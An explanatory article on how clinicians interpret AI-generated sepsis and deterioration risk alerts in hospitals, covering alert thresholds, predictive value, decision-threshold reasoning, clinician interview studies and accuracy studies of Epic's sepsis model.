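# What clinicians need to know when an AI system flags a patient as at risk

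## The risk alert and the decision it asks for

Many hospitals run prediction models on inpatients' electronic records to identify people who may soon become dangerously ill. The model gives each patient a risk score, which it updates as new measurements come in. When the score rises above a set level, called the alert threshold, the software sends a member of staff a risk alert for that patient. These models usually predict sepsis or deterioration. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Deterioration is broader and covers any worsening that leads to death, cardiac arrest or emergency transfer to intensive care.

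The argument for these systems is that they can warn clinicians earlier. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, note that clinicians often care for many patients at once and may not recognize the early signs of decline. A racing heart, low blood pressure or fast breathing may precede a cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer by several hours, according to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a September 2026 review of randomized trials. But most alerts are false, and the clinician who receives one has a few minutes to choose between walking to the bedside, starting treatment and carrying on with other work.

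### From the record to the message

At Stanford Hospital, where Gallo and colleagues did their study, the score came from the Epic Deterioration Index, a formula built into Epic's widely used record system. Every 15 minutes, the software calculated a score between 0 and 100 from 31 clinical measures in each patient's record. After testing the formula on its own past patients, the hospital set the threshold at 65. When a patient's score reached 65, the system automatically sent the nurse and physician a message with instructions to hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist of possible reasons for the decline. The message also prompted them to consider preventive steps, but the hospital did not require any particular one.

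Epic's sepsis model runs on a similar schedule. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's second version as a large set of decision trees that uses 66 inputs and produces a new score every 15 minutes. Each health system sets its own threshold.

The patient data behind a score can contain errors and gaps. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe CHARTwatch, a deterioration model that runs hourly at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They found a body temperature of 700 °C, a typing error, in the records they used to build it, and had to trim extreme values before the model could use the data. Where a measurement was missing, the software carried the last one forward, so a score at two in the afternoon may rest partly on a blood test from dawn.

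The choice of threshold determines how many sick patients the alert catches and how many well ones it flags by mistake. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 40 of them develop sepsis. The alert fires for 24 of those 40 and for 96 of the other 960. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it flags, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it doesn't flag, is 864 out of 960, or 90%. Staff see 120 alerts, of which 24 are right, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) is 20%. The number needed to evaluate is one divided by that share, so staff must check five patients to find one case. The positive predictive value is low despite the 90% specificity because sepsis is uncommon. Real figures can be lower, and Tuttle and colleagues measured 14.5% for Epic's model at one threshold. A lower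 threshold would catch more of the 40 patients but usually make each alert less likely to be right. Clinicians at St. Michael's weighed this tradeoff directly and recommended about two false alerts for every true one.

A score can rank patients well and still mislead anyone who takes it for a probability. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a cancer model whose outputs are divided by ten. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is now told it is 4% and turns down a biopsy he needs. The altered model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its stated risks do not match observed frequencies. In a calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100 but is not an absolute probability, so a score of 40 does not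 mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

### How the message arrives

An alert may be an interruptive pop-up, which Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, define as one that the user must act on or acknowledge. It is hard to miss and interrupts the clinician's work. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* advises designers to keep pop-ups for severe risks, to put the danger, its cause and its severity at the top, and to make other details available with a click.

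A page or call reaches people who are away from a screen. CHARTwatch sends its high-risk alerts to phones that the medical team and the charge nurse carry. The health system Kaiser Permanente says its software scans records hourly for patients at significant risk of decline in the next 12 hours. Alerts go first to a specially trained nurse who works remotely. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project team removed the scores from ward staff's dashboards. The remote nurse reads the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, and the two review the case together before anyone consults the physician, who then hears about the patient from a colleague.

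A passive display doesn't interrupt staff, but busy staff may not look at it. The CONCERN system puts a green, yellow or red icon beside each name on the patient list, and staff can double-click it for more detail. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested it in two US health systems in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. CHARTwatch also has passive features. Doctors see each patient's risk group on the list they use to organize their work, and charge nurses get an email twice a day, which helps them match experienced nurses to the sickest patients for the next shift.

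Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, built two versions of the same recommendation for a heart-failure drug, one as a pop-up that interrupted ordering and the other as a noninterruptive item in a sidebar.

Hospitals also suppress some alerts, mainly to limit alert fatigue, the dulling of attention that comes with too many alerts. The absence of a new alert is therefore weak evidence that a patient has improved. After CHARTwatch sends an alert to the team's phones, it sends no more about that patient for 48 hours, and a new alert follows only if the patient's risk category has dropped and then climbed back. Patients who return from intensive care trigger no alerts for 24 hours, and since March 2022 no patient has triggered more than five.

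### One patient, seen by two people

Ruth Keller is an invented patient. She is 71, and two days ago surgeons removed part of her bowel and joined the ends. Her heart rate was 82 at six this morning, 94 at ten and 108 at two in the afternoon. Her blood pressure has fallen slightly and her temperature is 37.8 °C. Staff on many surgical wards take these measurements only every four to six hours, so her record holds just three readings for the day. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* reports this routine on two wards in London. At ten past two her risk score passes the threshold, and the system alerts her nurse and the doctor on duty.

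The nurse has been on the ward since morning. Mrs. Keller walked to her chair yesterday but would not today. She has had more pain since about eleven, she looks pale, and she needs two liters of oxygen instead of one. Little of this is in the record in a form a model could use. Rossetti and colleagues list signs like these, such as a change in pallor alongside a small rise in oxygen needs, among those that nurses notice and physiological data may miss. *The fifth vital sign?* treats nurses' worry as a predictor of deterioration in its own right.

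Mrs. Keller's doctor is two floors away. At the US hospital that *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes, a physician team may have up to 20 patients across many units and consults the record on mobile devices, while nurses spend most of the day on one unit. The doctor knows that the join in Mrs. Keller's bowel was difficult to make and could leak, and that her usual beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, has been on hold since the operation. The missing drug alone might explain her pulse, but so might pain, dehydration, bleeding, a clot in the lung or an infection around the join.

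In the next ten minutes the nurse can repeat the measurements, look at the wound and feel the abdomen, check how much urine the patient has passed, and call the doctor or the rapid response team. The doctor can phone the nurse, come to the bedside, order blood tests or a scan, start antibiotics and fluids, call the surgeon, or ask for an intensive care bed. Either can also wait for the next set of readings.

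### When to act

Doctors have a formal rule for choices like this, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought into medicine. Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Let B be the benefit of acting rightly: how much better off a sick patient is with the action than without it. Let H be the harm of acting needlessly: how much worse off a well patient is with the action than without it. Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average when

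pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B).

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. Different actions therefore have very different thresholds. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extremes: clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills fast, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lump.

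For Mrs. Keller, the values below use the harm of one needless five-minute check as their unit. They are invented, and a real team might argue over every one.

| Action | H | B | Act when p exceeds | Patients treated this way per true case, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at her now | 1 | 49 | 1/50 = 2% | 50 |
| Start antibiotics and fluids | 20 | 60 | 20/80 = 25% | 4 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 60 | 60 | 60/120 = 50% | 2 |

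An unnecessary look takes a few minutes. Unnecessary antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and gut infections. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, as Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. An unnecessary transfer disrupts a frail patient's care and takes a bed that someone else may need. The last column restates the threshold as a count. Vickers and colleagues do the same for prostate biopsy. A doctor who will do ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

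An alert that is right one time in five thus easily justifies checking on Mrs. Keller, but it is not quite enough to justify antibiotics and far from enough to justify intensive care. The findings from the check then change p. A rigid abdomen would raise it above all three thresholds, while a soft abdomen in a comfortable patient would lower it. The downside of checking can change too, since a nurse's sixth check in an hour may take time from a patient who is worse off.

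Deterioration needs a more careful version of the rule, because it is defined by the arrest or transfer that treatment should prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula counts the outcome twice in such cases. They instead compare the patient's risk of the event without treatment to a threshold equal to the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a heart drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 20% of heart attacks, and the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, it is worth giving to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 5%. If it prevents only 10%, the threshold doubles to 10%. Even a perfectly accurate deterioration alert therefore doesn't justify treatment if nothing the team could do would prevent the event.

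### What an alert can carry

More information helps with the decision if it could move p across one of these thresholds, change the estimate of benefit or harm, or bring to mind an action nobody had considered. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest thinking of an AI interface in roughly this way, as a collection of separate cues that each influence reasoning. Most research has instead assumed a single recommendation that the user accepts or ignores. "Explanation" in the wide sense covers any cue that appears with an alert and lets the clinician judge it.

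| Kind of information | Question it answers | For Mrs. Keller |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | How high is her risk? | 68, with a threshold of 65 |
| Reasons | Which data raised the score? | Heart rate, blood pressure |
| Trend | Is she getting worse, and how fast? | Heart rate 82, 94, 108 over eight hours |
| History | What in her past changes the meaning of these numbers? | New bowel join; beta-blocker on hold |
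| Cited source | Where can staff check this? | The 2 p.m. chart entry; a sepsis guideline |
| Confidence | How sure is this particular prediction? | Less sure than usual: the blood tests are eight hours old |
| Track record | How often have alerts like this one been right here? | One in five |
| Proposed action | What should happen next? | Examine her abdomen and repeat the measurements |

Some of these are easy to confuse. Confidence applies to one prediction about one patient, while a track record covers many past alerts. Reasons can only come from data that the model used, which often doesn't include the patient's history. For example, if the model has no input for drugs on hold, its reasons can't include the beta-blocker. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), an interview study, found that clinicians needed to know about such gaps. The age of the data matters too. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach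 For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) lists questions for a diabetes model, including what the patient's blood-sugar measure was when the software made the prediction.

Existing systems supply different parts of the table. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes CONCERN's detail screen, which shows the factors behind the patient's level, a 72-hour trend line and links to the chart data. Stanford's message came with a proposed action, which was the meeting and its checklist.

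### Explaining the score and explaining the patient

Much of the technical literature uses "explanation" in a narrower sense. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* defines explanations as simplified representations of how a model's inputs affect its predictions. The usual form is feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to the score. For Mrs. Keller, it might show that heart rate contributed most. That could be an accurate account of the calculation and still leave open whether her bowel is leaking or she simply needs her usual tablet.

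*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a September 2026 editorial, states that an attribution does not by itself identify a causal mechanism or an effective treatment. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality Risk* gives the example of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, which may rank high among the reasons for a predicted death because doctors give it to unstable patients; a clinician who stopped the drug for that reason could do great harm. This limit matters even more for CONCERN, because its model works from nurses' documentation. A red icon may appear largely because a nurse took extra measurements and wrote extra notes overnight. The doctor learns from it that a colleague is worried, but has to ask the nurse or examine the patient to find out what illness is behind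 the worry.

To explain the patient's condition, *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) proposes contextual explanations, which add medical knowledge that the model did not use but that clinicians would normally reason with. For Mrs. Keller, that might mean comparing the common causes of a fast pulse two days after bowel surgery with her own history. The two kinds of explanation catch different mistakes. If someone had typed 108 for a pulse of 80, the attribution would lead the nurse to the incorrect entry. Telling a leak from a missed beta-blocker takes an examination, a blood test or a scan.

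## What clinicians ask for in interviews and design studies

Researchers have asked nurses and doctors what an alert should include, usually in interviews of an hour or less. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units by video, and also showed them explanations that contradicted each other. Eleven had worked with decision software, none of which used AI, and the other three worked with paper charts.

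Each participant looked at two real cases on a prototype screen. The model behind it predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score, a points system for abnormal vital signs. Its predictions were correct for both patients. Beside each prediction, the screen showed two lists of the three inputs that had contributed most, each from a different method of feature attribution. For the first patient, one list began with the vital sign that set off the alarm, and the other left that sign out. For the second patient, both lists included the right sign but ranked it differently. Two methods can give different results for the same prediction because they estimate an input's influence differently.

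The disagreement didn't worry the participants much. Three pointed out that different reasons can lead to the same clinical decision, and six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, and would work out the cause at the bedside. Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians tolerate conflicting reasons as long as the alert is right and the reasons make clinical sense. Both alerts in the study were right, but that condition is hard to apply on a ward, where most alerts are wrong and clinicians don't yet know whether the one they have just received is right.

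The interviews also produced a list of wishes and opinions, with a count of how many people raised each one.

| Point raised | Participants, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| An explanation should prompt a review of the patient in their wider context | 12 |
| Agreement with the clinician's own reasoning builds trust | 12 |
| Repeated use and accurate predictions build trust | 11 |
| Show usable data, such as trends in vital signs, in time to act | 10 |
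| Add history and comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) | 9 |
| Evidence that the tool works builds trust | 9 |
| Keep explanations short, simple and optional | 7 |
| State the level of certainty and any likely bias | 6 |
| Accurate predictions earn more trust than accurate explanations | 6 |

Each count is the number of participants who mentioned a point at least once in an open conversation, so a low number is weak evidence that clinicians don't care about it. The sample was also friendly, because the team first approached clinicians it had worked with, and they suggested others. Most other interview studies in this field are similar, with seven to 20 volunteers from one or two hospitals. Agreement among these studies shows that a wish is common, but not how common.

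### What changed, and when

Clinicians ask for trends in nearly every study. Rahman and colleagues' participants wanted to see how breathing rate or blood pressure had changed over time, and had little use for facts such as length of stay. One senior nurse remarked that everyone already knows a long stay raises the risk of complications.

*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly why clinicians want trends. The researchers interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, where software calculates an early warning score from each new set of vital signs. A registrar (a doctor in specialist training) said that some patients always have a fast heart rate, and that the worry is when it is new. A junior doctor described a patient whose systolic blood pressure normally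 sits at 95 and who feels well at 89. Because the threshold is 90, the nurse must phone the doctor in the middle of the night.

*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Weissman, 2022) reports interviews with 15 nurses and prescribers at the University of Pennsylvania. The clinicians worked through two simulated cases of possible sepsis, then described the alert they would like. They asked for trends in fever, heart rate and laboratory results beside the prediction. These are already in the patient's record, but one prescriber complained of having to scroll to find a patient's earlier white cell count.

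Evidence on whether clinicians want to see a trend in the risk score itself is mixed. Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026), in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, spent three days with 14 staff of a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, which looks after people who have had heart or lung surgery. One doctor would worry more about a score that rose quickly, and might take a falling score as a sign of recovery. By contrast, a team at Duke University Hospital that already displayed the score's trend line made it less prominent after interviewing users.

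Clinicians also care how old the data are. Barry and colleagues heard that nurses fall behind with charting when the unit is busy, and a surgeon doubted a prediction that might rest on vital signs several hours old. Another clinician had worked with a sepsis alert that arrived about four hours after the change it reported, by which time the patient might have recovered. Barry and colleagues therefore suggest a warning when data are missing or older than a set limit.

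Clinicians also want to be able to check a warning when it comes, but an early warning may arrive before the patient shows signs they can check. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who had used a sepsis alert called TREWS for at least six months. On clinicians' advice, its developers held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues think this delay probably helped staff accept the system. At Duke, where the model looked four hours ahead, a nurse described emergency doctors who saw stable vital signs and declined to treat, which the nurse felt missed the point of a prediction.

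### What the model did not see

Nine of the 14 Australian clinicians wanted the patient's history and other illnesses shown beside the alert. Blythe and colleagues gave examples of how a missing fact can reverse the meaning of a number. A patient with chronic lung disease may always have low oxygen. A patient being treated for septic shock may have low blood pressure for the next four to eight hours, as the team expects. After a stroke caused by a blocked artery, blood pressure often stays high for a day or two as part of the body's response, and an alert that led staff to lower it quickly could do harm.

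Prescribers in Weissman's study said it would help them choose an antibiotic to know about a patient's earlier courses of antibiotics, past culture results, cancer and weakened immune system, among other things. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. One nurse also considered past admissions, and would hesitate to discharge a patient who had already returned from the ward three or four times, even when the numbers looked right. On the cardiothoracic unit, cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, is common and can look like sepsis. Staff there thought this made the hospital's general sepsis model unreliable for their patients, and they rarely used it.

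Software could fetch most of these facts from the record, but others, such as Mrs. Keller's pallor and her refusal to walk to the chair, can only be observed at the bedside. A Bristol doctor insisted on standing at the end of the bed to look at the patient, and gave the example of delirium, where a patient may need constant attention that the data barely reflect. Doctors in Brisbane gave more weight to a nurse's worry than to the score.

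### How sure the prediction is

Six of Rahman and colleagues' participants wanted to know how certain a prediction was, and one doctor asked for "shades of confidence" instead of a single score. When asked how high the confidence should be before an alert was worth sending, the cardiothoracic staff gave figures of 75% or higher. A new nurse suggested 85% to 90% and didn't want to hear about a 50% or 60% chance, while one doctor would ignore anything below 99.999999%.

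These figures are far above both what real alerts achieve and the 2% that justifies a quick look at Mrs. Keller. The cardiothoracic staff named their numbers without seeing a prototype or a case. They were probably imagining one more alarm on a unit where, by one nurse's estimate, 85% of alarms are already false. Their answers are better evidence of how burdensome an interruption feels than of what the threshold should be.

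Clinicians also disagree about whether risk should be shown as a number. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of AI decision tools, and clinicians in five of them questioned the use of percentages. The team behind an Austrian tool for predicting delirium replaced its percentages with three risk levels soon after launch, and staff found it easier to pick out patients close to the next level. Percentages helped clinicians decide whom to see first but caused trouble when they had to interpret a single patient's figure.

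Weissman's participants, by contrast, liked statements such as an 80% chance of septic shock within 24 hours. One doctor would start antibiotics sooner if told that a patient's risk of dying in hospital was above 30%. Unlike a bare percentage, both statements name the predicted event. They would also need to come from a calibrated model.

Barry and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing information, which staff can reduce by updating the chart or ordering a test, from uncertainty that remains whatever they do. One sepsis prototype in the review by Parsons and colleagues uses this idea by displaying the uncertainty in a patient's risk over the next four hours and proposing laboratory tests that would narrow it. The six clinicians who tried it were keen to see how different tests would affect the prediction.

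### What to do next

A nursing coordinator on the cardiothoracic unit wanted alerts to answer "What should I do about this thing?", for example by suggesting a blood draw or more blood pressure medicine. In Weissman's interviews, a prescriber recalled dismissing countless sepsis pop-ups that listed vital signs but didn't suggest what to do. Parsons and colleagues found that tools proposing something specific, such as a drug dose, a fluid volume or a laboratory test, generally received more favorable comments than tools that gave only a risk score.

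Clinicians may still object to a recommendation or ignore it. An intensive care doctor compared one recommended dose of fluid to sprinkling water on the patient. A clinician in China felt that a very directive system seemed designed to replace doctors. Users of a tool for dosing the antibiotic vancomycin liked its purpose but seldom followed its concrete advice, which came without reasons.

Clinicians in 13 of the 21 studies wanted reasons for a patient's risk score, mainly reasons that pointed to something they could change. Citing the patient's age didn't help them. An anesthetist using a surgical risk model asked what the blood pressure should be to lower the risk. Feature attribution can't answer that question because it explains only the score. Blythe and colleagues' interviewees also wanted causal insight, which most risk models can't provide. Clinicians who ask for "actionable" reasons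 are therefore often asking for knowledge about treatment, which has to come from a source other than the model.

Blythe and colleagues also describe how alerts can be useful without a recommendation. Their participants treated an alert as a prompt to think of possible causes and test them. A nurse manager described how, on seeing a high score and a fast pulse, they would think of a clot in the lung and rule it out before considering milder explanations. Alerts that name a disease are riskier. A nurse educator had watched colleagues become fixated on sepsis when the real cause was unrelated. Blythe and colleagues recommend that software not suggest diagnoses until someone has examined the patient.

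Three of the Australian intensive care clinicians disagreed and wanted a detailed analysis of the likely causes. One of them, a junior nurse, wanted the word "sepsis" at the top. Interviews can't show which design leads to fewer mistakes. An alert could respect both concerns by leading with a neutral task and keeping the possible causes a click away. For example, it could prompt staff to repeat Mrs. Keller's measurements and look at her wound, which would leave the cause open, unlike a headline reading "sepsis".

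### Proof that it works here

A doctor in Rahman and colleagues' study would trust a tool sooner if it had consistently outperformed clinicians in a hospital like the doctor's own. The TREWS users asked for similar evidence. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had built and tested the model on, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. Many others used the system because a colleague or head of department had recommended it.

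Clinicians' own experience with a tool counts for at least as much as its accuracy figures. A nursing coordinator on a cardiothoracic unit wanted to "see it out-think me." A doctor there said that staff would trust a new tool with impressive accuracy figures for a couple of months, then judge it for themselves.

Clinicians may misjudge a tool if they rely on the few alerts they have seen themselves. Suppose one in five of a tool's alerts is correct and a doctor receives five, each about a different patient. The chance that all five are false is 0.8^5, or about 33%. About one doctor in three would see only false alerts and might conclude that the tool never works, while a luckier colleague might come to rely on it. Clinicians also don't reliably learn which patients the tool missed or which they missed themselves. Several emergency doctors at Duke asked for feedback on sepsis cases that the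 model had caught and they had missed. A hospital's own count of correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

### Nurses and doctors

The Duke interviews are the best evidence on what happens when one professional relays an alert to another. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a model that shows emergency patients as cards colored by risk and gives no reasons. Rapid response nurses watch the cards from elsewhere in the hospital, check the chart of anyone at high risk and phone the emergency doctor. Interviews with eight of these nurses and seven of the doctors began four months after launch.

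Doctors sometimes asked the nurses who phoned them why the model rated a patient as high risk when the patient didn't look septic. The nurses couldn't explain the score, so some opened with what they had read in the chart, such as the patient's cough and the tests already under way, and then asked whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. Doctors found these calls harder to ignore than pop-ups, though still disruptive. Nurses who felt unsure sometimes waited for more results to reach the record before they phoned, which delayed the calls.

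The nurses rated the model's accuracy more highly than the doctors did. The nurses saw every patient on the screen, and the project team gave them figures on the program's success. The doctors mostly encountered the model through phone calls, often about patients they already suspected of having an infection. One said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call within the hour. Helping to develop the program may also have influenced the ratings, since three of the eight nurses had done so but only one of the seven doctors had.

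In Brisbane, doctors found a points total arbitrary and preferred the probability of a specific event. Nurses, who receive the alert first and must respond to it, cared more about what they had to do at each score. A senior nurse doubted that many clinicians, especially beginners, think in probabilities. But the nurses didn't want rigid instructions, and the experienced ones complained most about fixed rules that tied every score to a response and, in their view, discouraged colleagues from asking why a patient had changed. Three doctors warned against relaxing the emergency-call criteria just because alerts kept repeating.

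Nurses also use alerts to support a case they are already making. A nurse in Weissman's study remembered an old sepsis alert that required a doctor to come to the bedside and agree on a plan. In a study that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, a nurse thought a prediction could help justify keeping a patient in hospital when doctors were eager to discharge them. When nurses use an alert this way, the reasons it gives have to persuade the person they phone, who may not be able to see the screen.

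### Juniors and seniors

Many clinicians believe that alerts and explanations help beginners most. Parsons and colleagues found this view in seven of their 21 studies, and participants in Brisbane thought scores would have been more useful when they first started practice. Junior staff there valued having a score to support them when they needed to call a senior colleague. One junior doctor said that when they were undecided, seeing a reasonable chance of sepsis on the screen would help them decide to order blood cultures.

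Much of the testimony about who would benefit from these systems, however, comes from clinicians describing someone else. Only two of Rahman and colleagues' participants cited experience as a reason for needing explanations, and the paper's illustrative quotation comes from a senior nurse talking about junior staff. Emergency specialists at Duke thought Sepsis Watch would suit trainees or smaller hospitals. A prescriber in Philadelphia who routinely treated infections recommended the alert for surgeons. Some of Weissman's nurses thought it would be more useful to prescribers, who spend less time at the bedside. Saying that a tool is for others can be a polite way to decline it. A few beginners did speak for themselves, including a new cardiothoracic nurse who expected to benefit. But Weissman's participants all had less than ten years of hospital experience and Clark and colleagues recruited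 no senior doctors, so neither study could compare clinicians early and late in their careers.

Beginners may also be the most likely to rely too heavily on a score. Senior nurses in Brisbane had seen staff worry about a patient and still not call for help, because the score had not reached the threshold.

### Whether reasons matter less with time

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less as users learn how well it performs. They borrow the idea from a theory of trust in which people first accept a tool because they expect it to be useful, and later because it has proved useful. Their interviews partly support this, since eleven participants said that repeated use and accurate predictions build trust. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, about a prototype, so they couldn't observe whether the need for explanations declined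 with use.

The TREWS interviews come closer to a test of the claim, because those clinicians had used the system for months. Few understood how it worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked each measurement against a fixed limit. They used it anyway, and didn't think that knowing the logic behind an alert would change their decision. This fits the claim, but Henry and colleagues have no interviews from the first weeks of use, and these clinicians may never have cared about the calculation. They could also see some reasons for concern, because the alert page listed the patient's measurements with a star beside the most important ones, and the patient already had a sign of organ dysfunction that they could check.

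Other experienced users still wanted explanations. The Brisbane clinicians routinely worked with their early warning score and had been trained in it, but nurses were frustrated that nobody in the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its totals. At Duke, the nurses came to trust Sepsis Watch without explanations as they saw its predictions come true, but some doctors still wanted to know why it had flagged a patient.

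One problem with the claim is that it combines clinical experience with experience of using the alert. A nurse with 20 years in intensive care may be new to an alert that a junior doctor has used every day since qualifying. Rahman and colleagues themselves expect senior clinicians to look at an explanation mainly when the output contradicts what they expected or offers something new. This suggests a better rule, that the need for reasons depends on how surprising the alert is. Even a veteran user would then want reasons when the alert flagged a patient who seemed well. The rule would also explain why clinicians so often ask for reasons that are brief and optional.

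Even clinicians who want reasons may not read them. Henry and colleagues found that other work left TREWS users little time to explore features such as the starred measurements. In six of the 21 studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians lacked the time to make full use of their tools. Most of the 21 studies tested systems outside routine care, where clinicians had no other patients waiting.

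## How often alerts are right, from accuracy studies

Accuracy studies compare a model's scores with what later happened to the patients, often over tens of thousands of hospital stays. Their results vary a great deal. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) note that reported accuracy changes with the dataset, care setting, study design and how far ahead the model predicts, and that most of the evidence is retrospective.

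Most of these studies summarize accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so a nurse can't tell from it how likely an alert is to be right.

### Epic's sepsis model and its revision

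Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. A University of Michigan team later tested it on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The alert fired for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the lower AUC to how Epic built the model. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. Epic disputed the study, according to the journalist Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

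The second version of the sepsis model came out in 2022, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four US health systems that had retrained it. The study covered 227,091 stays, including emergency visits that ended the same day, and 3.3% of the stays involved sepsis. To compare the sites, the researchers calculated the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of the sepsis stays at each one.

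| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC, by stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, by stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value of one high score, over the next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| High scores to check per true case within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

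At these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Sites with a higher AUC didn't always have a higher positive predictive value. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that begin in hospital. Of the four systems, it did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis started in the emergency department. Those two systems also included community or safety-net hospitals, while the Michigan and Oregon patients all came from large academic centers.

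The 60% figure leaves out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If Michigan's excluded cases were counted as misses, the share caught there would fall from 60% to about 42%.

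The revision was still clearly better than the first version, which ran unseen in the background at the same hospitals. The first version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

### One thousand hospital stays

Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, around Boston, without showing the scores to staff. They used the general model, not retrained on local patients, and a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%.

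Out of 1,000 such stays, 33 involve sepsis. The model flags about 20 of those 33 (62%) and about 120 of the 967 stays without sepsis (12.4%).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged stays, 20 (about 14%) are true cases, so there are six false alerts for each true one. The model wrongly flags only about one in eight well patients, but there are 967 of them. For half of the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only 20 of them, which would take a specificity of about 98%.

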